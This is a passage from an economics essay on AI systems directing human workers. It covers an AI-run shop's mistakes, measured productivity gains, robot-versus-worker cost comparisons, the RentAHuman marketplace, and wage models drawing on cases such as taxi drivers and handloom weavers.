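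The shop's clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster in photos of the floor. He could see that both instructions were mistaken, and he lost little by ignoring them. A worker whose pay depended on completing every instruction would have found them harder to ignore.

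Luna was not a harsh boss. The clerk called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and that he worried more that Luna wasn't making money than about his colleague's dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in Stan's article that a human boss would probably have fired the tardy employee much sooner.

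Some of Luna's mistakes were about simple facts. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna wrongly told a journalist that the shop sold tea, and that it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a website's country menu. The café made a better start, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks into that experiment, when many customers may have come out of curiosity.

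One shop cannot show how much of the loss comes from AI management. A new shop with a human manager might also have lost money in its first five months, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop for comparison. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model weaker than the best available by late 2026. The trial does show that an agent can hire and direct people but still be bad at making them productive.

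### The measured gains and the tenfold estimate

The table below shows the main results as multiples of what workers produced without the change, as in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. It leaves out the part of their tenfold figure that comes from adding manual workers.

| Result or assumption | Multiple of previous output per worker |
|---|---|
| Peruvian legal analysts, cases finished on time | about 0.9 |
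| Alibaba support agents, speed of chats | 1.01 |
| Customer-support agents with the GPT-3 program | 1.15 |
| Pickers who believed an algorithm assigned their work | 1.16 to 1.18 |
| Lowest-skilled fifth of agents with the GPT-3 program | 1.36 |
| Estimate: AI makes workers more productive | 2 |
| Estimate: AI also makes firms better run | 6 |

It would take five successive gains of 15% to double output per worker, and about thirteen to multiply it by six.

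The customer-support studies mostly test the first part of the estimate, that AI can bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best. They support the idea that weaker workers have more to gain. But to reach Davidson and Hadshar's factor of two, AI would also have to help workers who are already good, and neither program clearly did. A program that learns mainly from top performers can copy their methods but needs another source of ideas to improve on them.

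The estimate also assumes AI as good as top human experts, and GPT-3 in 2020 was far below that level. Newer models could give better advice, which agents might then follow more often. Workers in the estimate also wear cameras and microphones, so an AI system could learn who handles difficult jobs well, which the Peruvian program could not.

Making AI managers more capable would not remove every limit on output. A more capable manager might not mistake an electrical cover for a coaster, but customers would still take time to reply, and pickers would still have to lift and carry. To gain more, firms would have to let AI change the work itself, for instance by moving the best-selling goods closer to the packing tables so that pickers walk less. Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain from better-run firms depends on much larger changes of this kind. The support programs could not change the work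 in this way. Luna had considerable freedom to do so, but only in one small shop, and used it badly.

The trials therefore provide no evidence that AI direction increases output severalfold, though they do not rule it out. Measured gains are up to about 18% on average, and larger for beginners. A warehouse with many new pickers has more reason to expect a large gain than one with experienced pickers.

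## Why firms adopt it, and how far it has spread

AI direction can be worth buying even if the gain is far less than tenfold. A firm profits when the extra output is worth more than the combined cost of the software, replacing workers who quit over it, and any extra pay needed to keep the rest. With output gains of around 15%, it may be profitable in some warehouses but not in others. Most firms in the United States and the larger EU countries already use some software to manage staff. A much smaller share of workers get their instructions from it, and AI agents that hire people on their own are still rare.

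### When direction pays

Suppose a warehouse picker costs the firm $25 an hour in wages, taxes and benefits. Call the amount this person gets done in an hour without AI direction a standard hour of work. The firm then installs software that directs each picker and raises output by 15%, as the GPT-3 program did for customer-support agents. The software costs $1 for each hour worked. Some pickers dislike it and leave, and recruiting and training their replacements adds another $1.50. An hour of labour now costs $27.50 and produces 1.15 standard hours, so a standard hour costs

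($25 + $1 + $1.50) ÷ 1.15 = $23.91

The firm saves $1.09, or a little over 4%. A warehouse that needs 100,000 standard hours a year would save about $109,000.

The three costs are invented, but they show how narrow the margin can be. Software and turnover together add 10% to the cost of an hour, so the firm loses money if output rises by less than 10%. With the 1.1% speed gain that Ni and colleagues measured at Alibaba, a standard hour would cost $27.20, more than before. With the 36% gain among the least skilled support agents, it would cost $20.22. With a 15% gain, the firm could raise pay by $1.25 an hour before the saving disappeared.

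Turnover costs more than the software in this example. Over a 2,000-hour year, $1.50 an hour comes to $3,000 per worker. If replacing a picker costs $6,000, that equals the cost of one extra departure a year for every two workers. Firms whose pickers already leave within months probably have the strongest reason to adopt the software, because they have less to lose from extra turnover and always have many beginners, who gain most from direction.

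If orders do not grow, the firm saves nothing until it cuts the hours it pays for, by about 13% in this example.

The calculation leaves out what managers gain. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, because they had more information and could decide faster. If each supervisor can oversee more pickers, the firm also saves on supervisors. Direction can also raise profits without raising output, if closer monitoring allows the firm to pay workers less.

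### Directing a person or buying a robot

The firm could buy a robot instead. Some of the best public cost figures are for Digit, a humanoid robot that moves plastic boxes around warehouses. Its American maker, Agility Robotics, published them in a 2026 securities filing. According to 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, a Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The total is about $400,000 over the five years Agility expects it to last. Leasing one costs $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee, according to Rojas's *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (2026).

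Nearly all of this cost is fixed, so the robot's hourly cost falls as it runs more hours. The right-hand column below divides that hourly cost by $23.91, the cost of a standard hour from a directed person. The result is how fast the robot must work, relative to an undirected person, to match the directed person's cost.

| How the firm uses the robot | Robot's cost per hour | Speed needed to match a directed person |
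|---|---|---|
| Buys it and runs it about 120 hours a week | $12.90 | 54% |
| Leases it and runs it 120 hours a week | $17.15 | 72% |
| Buys it and runs it for one shift (2,000 hours a year) | $40.00 | 167% |
| Leases it and runs it for one 40-hour shift a week | $51.44 | 215% |

In a warehouse that works one shift, the robot would have to be much faster than a person. Some industry estimates put the cost of a humanoid robot as low as $2 an hour, but Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, points out that this figure excludes the price of the machine.

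Robots do not seem to be that fast yet. Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At half a person's speed, even the cheapest option in the table costs $25.80 per standard hour, about $2 more than a directed person. The leased robot working the same long hours costs about $34.

That result depends heavily on wages. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour. With the same software and turnover costs, direction would cut the cost of that worker to $28.70 per standard hour. A half-speed robot would be cheaper than that if the firm bought it and ran it 120 hours a week. In busy warehouses with high wages, humanoids may therefore be close to competing with directed workers at the few jobs the robots can do. But 虎嗅网 notes that the 120-hour week comes from Agility's planning model, and that no customer has yet published a robot's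 price, working hours, need for human help and actual savings together for a single project.

The evidence on speed is also thin. Rojas reports that Agility has not said how many boxes Digit moves in an hour. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, made a rough estimate from a warehouse in Georgia where Digit robots moved 100,000 boxes in about 17 months, or 196 a day. That is roughly what one person moves in a shift. The robots may have stood idle for much of that time, so the figure is better evidence of their low output than of their speed. 虎嗅网, by contrast, reports that a logistics robot in China went from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, a skilled worker's pace, after six months of tuning. The published figures do not include the cost of the engineers who did the tuning.

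Humanoid robots still do very little of the world's warehouse work. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, counts nine customer sites and $1.8 million in sales for the company in 2025. Its Digit robots have worked about 65,000 hours in nearly three years, roughly what 31 full-time employees work in one year.

Firms also have reason to try direction first because it costs little to start. At $1 an hour, a warehouse with 50 full-time pickers would pay about $8,300 a month for the software. If output rose by 1% instead of 15%, the manager could cancel after a few months. Buying one Digit costs $220,000, and the lease starts with a $25,000 fee. A directed picker can also still do the rest of the job, such as spotting a leaking bottle or clearing a blocked aisle. If the firm replaced the picker with a Digit, it would need someone else to do those things.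 And because robots are improving, a firm that waits a year may get a better one, while using direction to cut costs in the meantime.

To set up direction, however, a firm has to pay for headsets, training and connecting the software to its stock records. In every country in the OECD survey, firms that had not adopted any such software most often gave high cost as the reason.

AI direction of workers at these prices would do little to delay robots. To compete with directed workers, a robot that cost $12.90 an hour would have to work at 54% of an undirected person's speed, up from 52% without direction. If direction raised output per worker sixfold, as Davidson and Hadshar's estimate implies, a standard hour would cost only $4.58, and the robot would have to be 2.8 times as fast as an undirected person. But good AI direction would speed up robots too, so the true effect would be smaller.

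### How many firms and workers

In the United States, 90% of managers told the OECD that their firms used at least one of the fifteen kinds of software in its survey. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, with little difference between them, and was 40% in Japan. American firms also use more kinds of software, with over three-quarters of managers reporting at least ten.

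European firms are more selective about how they use such software. About two-thirds of managers said their firms used it to instruct workers, and about as many said they used it for monitoring, but only 35% said they used it to evaluate performance. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to have software to reward good work (23%) than to punish poor work (14%). The second most common reason for not adopting the software was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States.

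Workers report much less algorithmic management than managers do. In 2024 and 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran AIM-WORK, a survey of working-age people in every EU country. It found that software automatically sets the schedules of 24% of workers and allocates tasks to 21%, though the latter figure reaches 40% in Poland. Only 2% are subject to strong forms of all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

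These results are compatible because one survey counts firms and the other counts workers. For example, of ten firms with 100 employees each, eight might use software to draw up rosters, but only for the 20 people in each firm who work shifts. A survey of managers would then find that 80% of firms use algorithmic management, while a survey of workers would find that it affects 16% of them.

The definitions also differ. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has a single tool, even one that only records when people work, and attributes its high figures to this broad definition. When the Joint Research Centre includes mild forms of monitoring and management, its categories add up to 60% of EU workers, which is much closer to the OECD's 79% of firms. Workers may also fail to notice software. A nurse who gets next month's roster from a ward manager may not know that a program generated it.

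The 2% figure is a poor guide to how many people work like the picker with the headset. It apparently counts only workers who are under both the monitoring typical of factories and the monitoring typical of offices, such as tracking of emails and computer use. A picker who never touches a computer could take instructions from software all day and still not be counted. The 7% of EU workers whose location is monitored and whose work is directed by software are a better match. Another 9% are in the office equivalent, where software tracks what people do on their computers and scores them.

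AIM-WORK found that automated direction is most common in transport, followed by health and manufacturing, and least common among managers, professionals and workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers. Shulman's argument might suggest nearly the opposite, that AI direction would spread first among untrained manual workers, since they have the most to learn from it. One likely reason for the low rate among cleaners is that their work leaves almost no data for software to use, whereas a delivery driver already carries a device that records each stop. AI systems that can interpret input from cameras and microphones could change this, but few employers had them when the survey took place.

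In AIM-WORK, 30% of EU workers used AI to do their jobs, most often for writing and translation. Most of them were probably using it as a tool, so the wide use of AI at work does not mean that AI is directing people.

### AI agents as direct employers

AI agents that hire people do much more than most of the software in these surveys. RentAHuman, the best-known public test of demand for such hiring, has attracted far more workers than jobs.

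RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch in February 2026, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). By 11 March it had over 590,000 workers and 11,300 paid tasks, or "bounties", according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). One of its founders said people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than 1% of registered workers would have had any work. A Wired journalist who lowered his rate to $5 an hour still heard nothing from the AI agents.

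Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all publicly visible listings on 20 February and found only 303 separate ones. These offered 12,049 places, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people, for example to follow a social media account. The site's homepage also gave its total of bounties as 12,049, which was apparently a count of places. The March figure of 11,300 may be a count of places too.

The median listing paid $25 per worker, and 37.5% paid less than $10. About a third of the listings (99 of 303) came through the site's channels for software. This share is only a rough measure of hiring by AI agents, because people can also use those channels and agents can use the ordinary website. Some of the 99 look like the work of software acting alone. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system paid people to phone a public library, ask about its opening hours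 and send the answer straight to a program. After the launch week, the share from software channels fell to 24%.

The site nevertheless labelled the requester "human" on all 99. YeckehZaare's count in May of 72 listings from agents or bots relied on the same kind of label, so the true number may have been higher.

Mehta and Deshkumar give contradictory figures for how many places were filled. They write that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) had filled at least some places, but they also list 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 makes sense only as a number of places, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049. Their breakdown by posting channel gives 0.8%. Total applications are 50,953 in the text but 29,953 in the breakdown, where the parts do add up to the total. Either way, there were between two and five applications for each place, and the site recorded very few hires.

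Some work may have gone unrecorded, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed show no places filled. Workers may sometimes have done the task without being paid. One of the researchers applied for a listing that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

The site was also a weak test of whether AI needs people for physical work, because people could do almost 92% of the listed tasks from anywhere. An account named Clawdia posted one of the exceptions through a software channel, asking someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 7.30 pm with a cold soft drink.

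By early December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage. Sign-ups had grown by only about 200,000 in nearly nine months, after more than half a million in the first two weeks. The homepage doesn't show how many tasks have been completed or how much money has been paid, so there is no public evidence on whether demand has caught up. The site now advertises to people as well as to agents, with offers such as holding a sign on a busy corner or testing an app.

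The company has found some customers. Y Combinator, one of its backers, says in its profile *RentAHuman* that the site has supplied people to record household chores for training robots and to work with an AI-managed laundromat. The profile lists three staff, and the founder's biography there claims $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Becher reports that workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account while requesters pay no subscription, so much of that revenue may have come from workers.

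The costs that determine whether a warehouse should direct its pickers also help explain the weak demand. For a $25 errand, an agent has to write instructions, choose among applicants (a median of 29 per listing in February) and check proof that the job was done. A warehouse manager whose picker is already in the building avoids most of that work. Hiring through a marketplace makes sense mainly for occasional jobs in places where the agent's owner has no staff. The owner also remains involved because no legal system recognises the agent as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes.

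Similar sites are even smaller. In March 2026 ai2hum, an Indian marketplace, displayed "1,700 paid out so far", apparently in rupees, which would be about $20. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a much older marketplace that let firms and their software send small online tasks to people, closed on 30 September 2026. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives no reason for the closure. AI can now do many of the online tasks that such sites used to offer, so marketplaces where agents hire people may come to depend on errands like the one in Barcelona.

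## What higher output does to wages when employers compete for workers

When employers compete for workers, they bid pay up towards the marginal product of labour, so people whose output rises should earn more, though employers with power over pay can keep some of the difference. But AI direction affects how many people can do a job as well as how much the work is worth. Cheap AI judgement makes physical work scarce relative to planning, which raises pay. It also supplies knowledge that used to take years to acquire, which brings in newcomers and lowers the pay of people who already had it. If output gains stay at the size researchers have measured so far, experienced workers will probably lose more from the newcomers than they gain from scarcity. If gains are as large as Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar expect, almost everyone in physical work could earn more until robots become cheap.

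### Why scarcity raises pay

A simple formula shows how scarcity works. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in an economy, such as planning and deciding, and L the amount of physical work. Output is

Y = 2CL ÷ (C + L)

Each input is useless without the other. The wage is the marginal product of physical work, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = 2C² ÷ (C + L)²

The dollar column below sets the starting wage at $18 an hour, the picker's outside option in the earlier example.

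| Situation | C | L | Output | Wage for physical work | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | $18 |
| AI makes cognitive work ten times as plentiful | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 | $60 |
| Displaced office workers also take physical jobs | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.39 | $50 |
| Robots raise physical work to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.50 | $18 |

When AI multiplies cognitive work by ten, output nearly doubles and the wage for physical work more than triples. Physical workers' share of output rises from half to 91%. Office workers earn far less, because the pay for a unit of cognitive work falls from 0.50 to less than 0.02.

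More AI soon adds little to the physical wage. Another tenfold increase, to C = 100, raises it only from 1.65 to 1.96. No amount of AI can raise it above 2, or $72 an hour, because in this formula one unit of physical work can never produce more than two units of output, however good the planning.

The ceiling of 2 comes from the choice of formula rather than from data. With Y = √(CL), the wage also starts at 0.50, but it reaches 1.58 at C = 10 and 5.00 at C = 100, and it has no ceiling. Under this formula, better planning can always make up for less lifting. That fits a warehouse poorly, but it is closer to the truth for services where customers will accept a video call instead of a visit.

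### Displaced office workers

A wage of 1.65 would attract office workers, whose own pay has collapsed. If their arrival doubles the physical workforce, the wage falls to 1.39. That reverses a little under a quarter of the rise, and physical workers still earn nearly three times the original wage.

The result is much worse for workers if there is less AI. Suppose office workers switch jobs whenever physical work pays more. Then the wage in this formula stays at 0.50 until AI alone supplies twice as much cognitive work as the office workers used to, by which point they have all moved to physical work. If AI supplies one unit, for example, half the office workers move, C and L both come to 1.5, and each person still earns 0.50. Output rises by half, and the owners of the AI receive the whole increase.

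How many people could move is uncertain. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. If all of them joined the other 40% in physical jobs, the physical workforce would be 2.5 times as large. With C = 10, the wage would then be 1.28, or about $46.

Real office workers would not move so easily. Some could not lift boxes all day, and many live far from the new jobs. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), Webb, an economist who studies automation, says that people who lose their jobs when a large plant closes usually find others, but often with a lasting pay cut of about 25%. Older workers in towns with a single large employer do worst. If displaced office workers have the same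 trouble, people already in physical jobs will face less competition, and the displaced will bear more of the cost.

Kording and Marinescu's own model is more detailed. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as lifting. Each uses workers and capital. The two sectors' outputs are complements, so the benefit of extra AI levels off, as it does in the simple formula. They call this "intelligence saturation".

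In the main simulation, the amount of AI is fixed, but AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. Wages first rise, because output grows, and then fall, because workers crowd into the tasks that remain. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages keep rising and level off only some time after AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector. Rapid growth in AI is therefore better for physical workers' pay than slow growth, as long as robots do not keep up.

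Kording and Marinescu's figures show the price of a given AI ability halving about every six months. That makes the faster case plausible, although a falling price doesn't show how fast the total amount of AI is growing. They also find that pay falls more steeply at high levels of automation if customers will accept a virtual service in place of a physical one. For example, a teaching assistant's pay would fall more steeply if parents thought a video lesson was as good as one in person.

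Their evidence for saturation is weaker than their reasoning. They point out that computers and the internet never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, that Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time, and that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful. None of this evidence involves AI that can run a factory. Their point that physical limits remain is more convincing, because it applies however capable AI becomes.

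### How robots limit pay

In the simple formula, robots add to L just as people do. When robots raise physical work to 10, the wage returns to 0.50, although output is ten times its level before AI. If people supply two of the ten units of physical work, they receive a tenth of output, whereas before AI they received all of it.

In this formula the wage depends only on the ratio of C to L, so if AI grew tenfold again, the wage would go back up to 1.65. In practice the cost of robots would prevent that, because no firm would pay a picker $60 an hour if a robot could do the same work for $15.

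Cost figures for the humanoid robot Digit give a rough idea of where this limit now stands. At its cheapest, working at half a person's speed, Digit costs $25.80 to do what an undirected person does in an hour. If AI direction raises a person's output by 15%, the firm can spend up to 15% more than that, or $29.67 an hour, before the robot becomes cheaper. In the earlier example, software and extra turnover cost $2.50 an hour, which leaves about $27 for wages, taxes and benefits. If the robot becomes as fast as an undirected person, that $27 falls to about $12.

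For now this limit applies only to the few jobs that a Digit can do, and only in busy warehouses. How fast it falls depends on the price and ability of robots. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation. The price of AI has fallen far faster than this rate of roughly 5% a year. Faster robots could bring the limit down much more quickly than falling prices, as the Digit example shows.

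Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this idea to all work. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do if it has enough computing power. For physical work, the computing power comes bundled with energy, and the AI controls machines. In the long run, workers earn at most what it would cost to reproduce their work by computer:

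wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace an hour of the person's work

A person who does a job frees computing power for other uses, so pay stays above zero. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. Computing power keeps expanding while the human workforce does not, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

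Some work could stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality and crafts. But the cost of automating this work would still limit its pay, because firms would automate pottery if a potter's pay rose above that cost.

The falling share is a result about the distant future. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those estimates, the world's computers together match at most about 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude because software often needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same task.

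Barnett (2025) reaches a darker conclusion in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* by adding inputs that are hard to expand. Barnett starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and railways. The fractions a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. Because AGI can replace workers in every task, each AI system adds to L. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour with no new capital cuts the wage by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage does not change.

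Land is harder to multiply. If it accounts for a tenth of production and capital for three tenths, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital still lowers the wage by about 21%. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But technology cannot improve forever, and AI systems could eventually use the land and energy that people need to grow food. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

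These probabilities are personal guesses, and they concern wages rather than living standards, since people could live on dividends or government support. A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work they give up relatively little to do. Barnett replies that comparative advantage ensures both sides gain from trade, but doesn't ensure that a person gains enough to buy food.

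Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about whether scarce resources will limit growth in output. In Restrepo's model, output can grow at the same rate as computing power, whereas Barnett expects land and energy to limit its growth. Both describe an economy in which machines can do all physical work, but Kording and Marinescu's assumption that robots improve more slowly than AI better fits the period of AI-coordinated labour.

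### When software supplies the skill

Some workers earn more because few others can do their jobs, and AI direction can remove that advantage. The scarcity formula leaves this out because it treats every hour of physical work as the same.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, explain this using two office jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping tasks and kept the problems that needed training. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows what happened to both jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2018, with wages adjusted for inflation.

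| Job | Employment | Average hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Their explanation assumes that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. It also assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task determines who can take the job. If software takes over that task, more people qualify and pay falls. If it takes over easy tasks instead, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones and pay rises. Newcomers to a simplified job gain because they can enter an occupation that used to exclude them, while the people already in it earn less.

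To test this, Autor and Thompson compared lists of the tasks in 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description contained words that are rare in ordinary English and belong mostly to one field. Relative to the economy as a whole, pay tended to fall and the number of jobs to grow in occupations that lost expert tasks, while pay tended to rise and the number of jobs to shrink in those that lost inexpert tasks. Word rarity is a crude measure of expertise, and much else changed over those four decades, including the growth of online retail. But the pattern also appeared when they predicted which occupations would lose expertise using only the routine tasks in each job in 1977.

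The picker with the headset is in much the same position as the inventory clerk, because most adults can do the walking and reaching that remain. An electrician's pay, by contrast, could rise if AI fills in the forms and looks up the regulations but can't teach someone to wire a crowded panel safely in a week. Manual jobs that depend on practised physical skill are therefore safer from this effect than those that depend on memorised information.

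*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) reaches a compatible result from a model of how firms share out problems. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass on the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. If AI can only advise, it helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it solves the problems they can't and competes for the solvers' work rather than theirs.

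If AI can also work alone, the most knowledgeable people gain most, because they can hand routine work to it cheaply. People with the least knowledge lose if the AI is only as good as an ordinary worker, because it takes their work and draws the best solvers away from helping them. They gain if it is as good as a solver, because they can get expert help cheaply. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would make pay more equal but reduce total output.

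The model covers cognitive work, and applying it to a warehouse extends it to physical work. AI in a headset can't pick up a shampoo bottle, so it can only advise. If the model holds there, new pickers would gain from that advice, and the supervisors and senior pickers who used to answer their questions would lose. Once robots can do the picking, the AI can work alone, and pickers are no longer protected by the AI's inability to do physical work.

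We can use the scarcity formula to see which effect is larger. Suppose anyone fit enough can earn $18 an hour in general physical work, and a picker who knows the building earns $24. If the headset makes that knowledge worthless, the experienced picker earns the same general wage as everyone else, and is better paid than before only if that wage rises by more than a third, to above $24.

With a 15% rise in output across the whole economy, about the gain from AI in the customer-support study, the formula gives a general wage of about $23.80 if office workers stay where they are. If they can move freely, the wage stays at $18. The newcomer gains if office workers stay and earns the same as before if they move, while the experienced picker loses either way. With ten times as much cognitive work, both would earn $50 even after office workers had moved. An office worker who used to earn $35 would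 also gain, but one who used to earn $80 would not.

New kinds of work could also restore some of the lost advantage. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of 2026 research by Autor and others, reports that workers in new kinds of jobs earn a premium because few people have the skills yet. This would help only if the new jobs need scarce skills. Some don't, such as recording household chores to train robots, which almost anyone can do.

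### What happened to taxi drivers

Taxi driving is the best real example of software opening a skilled job to newcomers. Navigation apps replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets, and ride-hailing apps such as Uber replaced their knowledge of where passengers wait. US employment of taxi drivers rose 209% between 2000 and 2018, according to MIT lecture slides (2026).

Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, used tax records to follow self-employed American drivers from 2010 to 2016. Uber reached cities in different years, so they could compare drivers in cities with and without it. In cities without a cap on taxi numbers, each year of Uber's presence raised the rate of entry into the industry by about 65% of its average.

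Four years after Uber arrived, established drivers in those cities who had earned less than $12,000 a year from driving were making about $600 less than they otherwise would have. Those who had earned more were making about $1,200 less, a drop of almost 7%. Low earners were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the industry in a given year, while high earners were no more likely to leave than before.

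Hourly pay may have fallen by more than these figures show. Abraham and colleagues used drivers' expenses to estimate that the drivers were covering about 80 more miles a week, but they call this estimate only suggestive.

In most cities that capped taxi numbers, low earners lost nothing, and high earners lost about a third as much as in cities without caps. In New York, which also had a cap but required rideshare drivers to take courses and pass an exam, both groups earned slightly more. The result for the other capped cities is surprising, because Uber brought in even more new drivers there than in uncapped cities. The caps may have left many people unable to get a taxi, so that the extra drivers mostly found extra passengers. Abraham and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure demand.

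The newcomers could get work, but they earned little from it. New drivers in 2016 made an average of $2,110 that year after expenses, compared with $7,190 for those who started in 2011. Many drove part-time, and 75% of the 2016 entrants also had wages from another job. The apps were particularly useful to people who had just lost a job. Four years after Uber arrived, losing a job raised a person's chance of becoming a driver by an amount equal to 79% of the average entry rate.

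An earlier study, *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), found a different split in census surveys from the 50 largest American metropolitan areas. After Uber arrived, hourly pay fell by up to 10% among drivers who were employees and rose by up to 10% among the self-employed. The paper suggests that Uber's drivers spent more of each hour carrying passengers, while ordinary taxis lost business. In San Francisco, rides per taxi fell by 65% between 2012 and 2014.

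Berger and colleagues found no job losses, but their employment estimates are too imprecise to rule them out. Abraham and colleagues point out that the survey mixed established drivers with newcomers, so the gain among the self-employed doesn't show that existing drivers did better. The tax records are stronger evidence on that question.

Neither study can separate the effect of navigation from that of Uber's other changes. The company also set its own fares, let drivers choose their hours and made it easier to become a driver. Passengers gained about $6.8 billion in 2015 from Uber's standard service alone, according to one estimate that Berger and colleagues cite.

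Established drivers' losses fit Autor and Thompson's theory, but 7% over four years is modest for an industry whose workforce was growing so quickly. Growth in demand probably absorbed many of the newcomers. Pickers could lose more if orders do not grow as taxi rides did.

### When sales do not keep up

If output per worker rises faster than sales, firms need fewer workers. The people they let go compete for other jobs, which pushes pay down there too. Whether sales rise depends on how much prices fall and how customers respond.

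Webb gives cash machines as a case where demand grew enough to offset the labour saved. The machines reduced the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened so many more branches that the total number of people working in them rose.

Sales are less likely to grow enough to keep everyone employed when wages are only part of a product's cost. If wages are the whole cost, doubling output per worker halves the price, and sales have to double to keep everyone employed. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, but sales still have to double. For example, if picking accounts for 40 cents of the price of an $8 bottle of shampoo, doubling every picker's output lowers the price by 20 cents, or 2.5%, and few people will buy more shampoo because of that. Once every warehouse has the software, pickers lose hours unless online shopping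 grows for other reasons.

Booming sales do not guarantee good pay either. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on British handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home or in small workshops. Spinning machines came before weaving machines, and the cheap yarn they made increased demand for weavers, who earned good money and set their own hours. Weaving was then the scarce input, as physical work is when AI makes planning cheap.

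The power loom, which did the weaving itself, spread between 1800 and 1820. The cotton industry kept growing, from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813. But handloom weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers in 1806 to earning 25% less than them by 1820. After inflation, their pay fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling.

Hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers stayed in the trade anyway. They disliked the dangerous conditions and strict control in the factories, and for two decades the factories did not grow fast enough to employ many of them. Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry. Until 1833, Britain had more handloom weavers than cotton factory workers. Factory owners made large profits, while average real wages across the country barely rose before the 1820s.

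The power loom is a precedent for robots rather than headsets, because it replaced the handloom weaver, whereas AI direction still needs the picker. The weavers' collapse is therefore weak evidence about pay while AI can only direct people, and stronger evidence about what could follow when robots can do the same work.

Even then the comparison is imperfect. Pickers in rich countries today can usually look for work in many other industries and may have a minimum wage and unemployment benefits, while the weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively. But the power loom took about two decades to spread, much longer than Shulman expects robots to take.

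## What closer monitoring does to pay

Closer monitoring can lower pay even if workers' skills and output stay the same. Software that shows how hard people work reduces the need for an efficiency wage, the extra pay that makes workers afraid to lose the job. But workers who dislike being watched can quit or ask for more money, so monitoring probably lowers pay most where workers have few other jobs to go to. Most of the evidence is about effort rather than pay.

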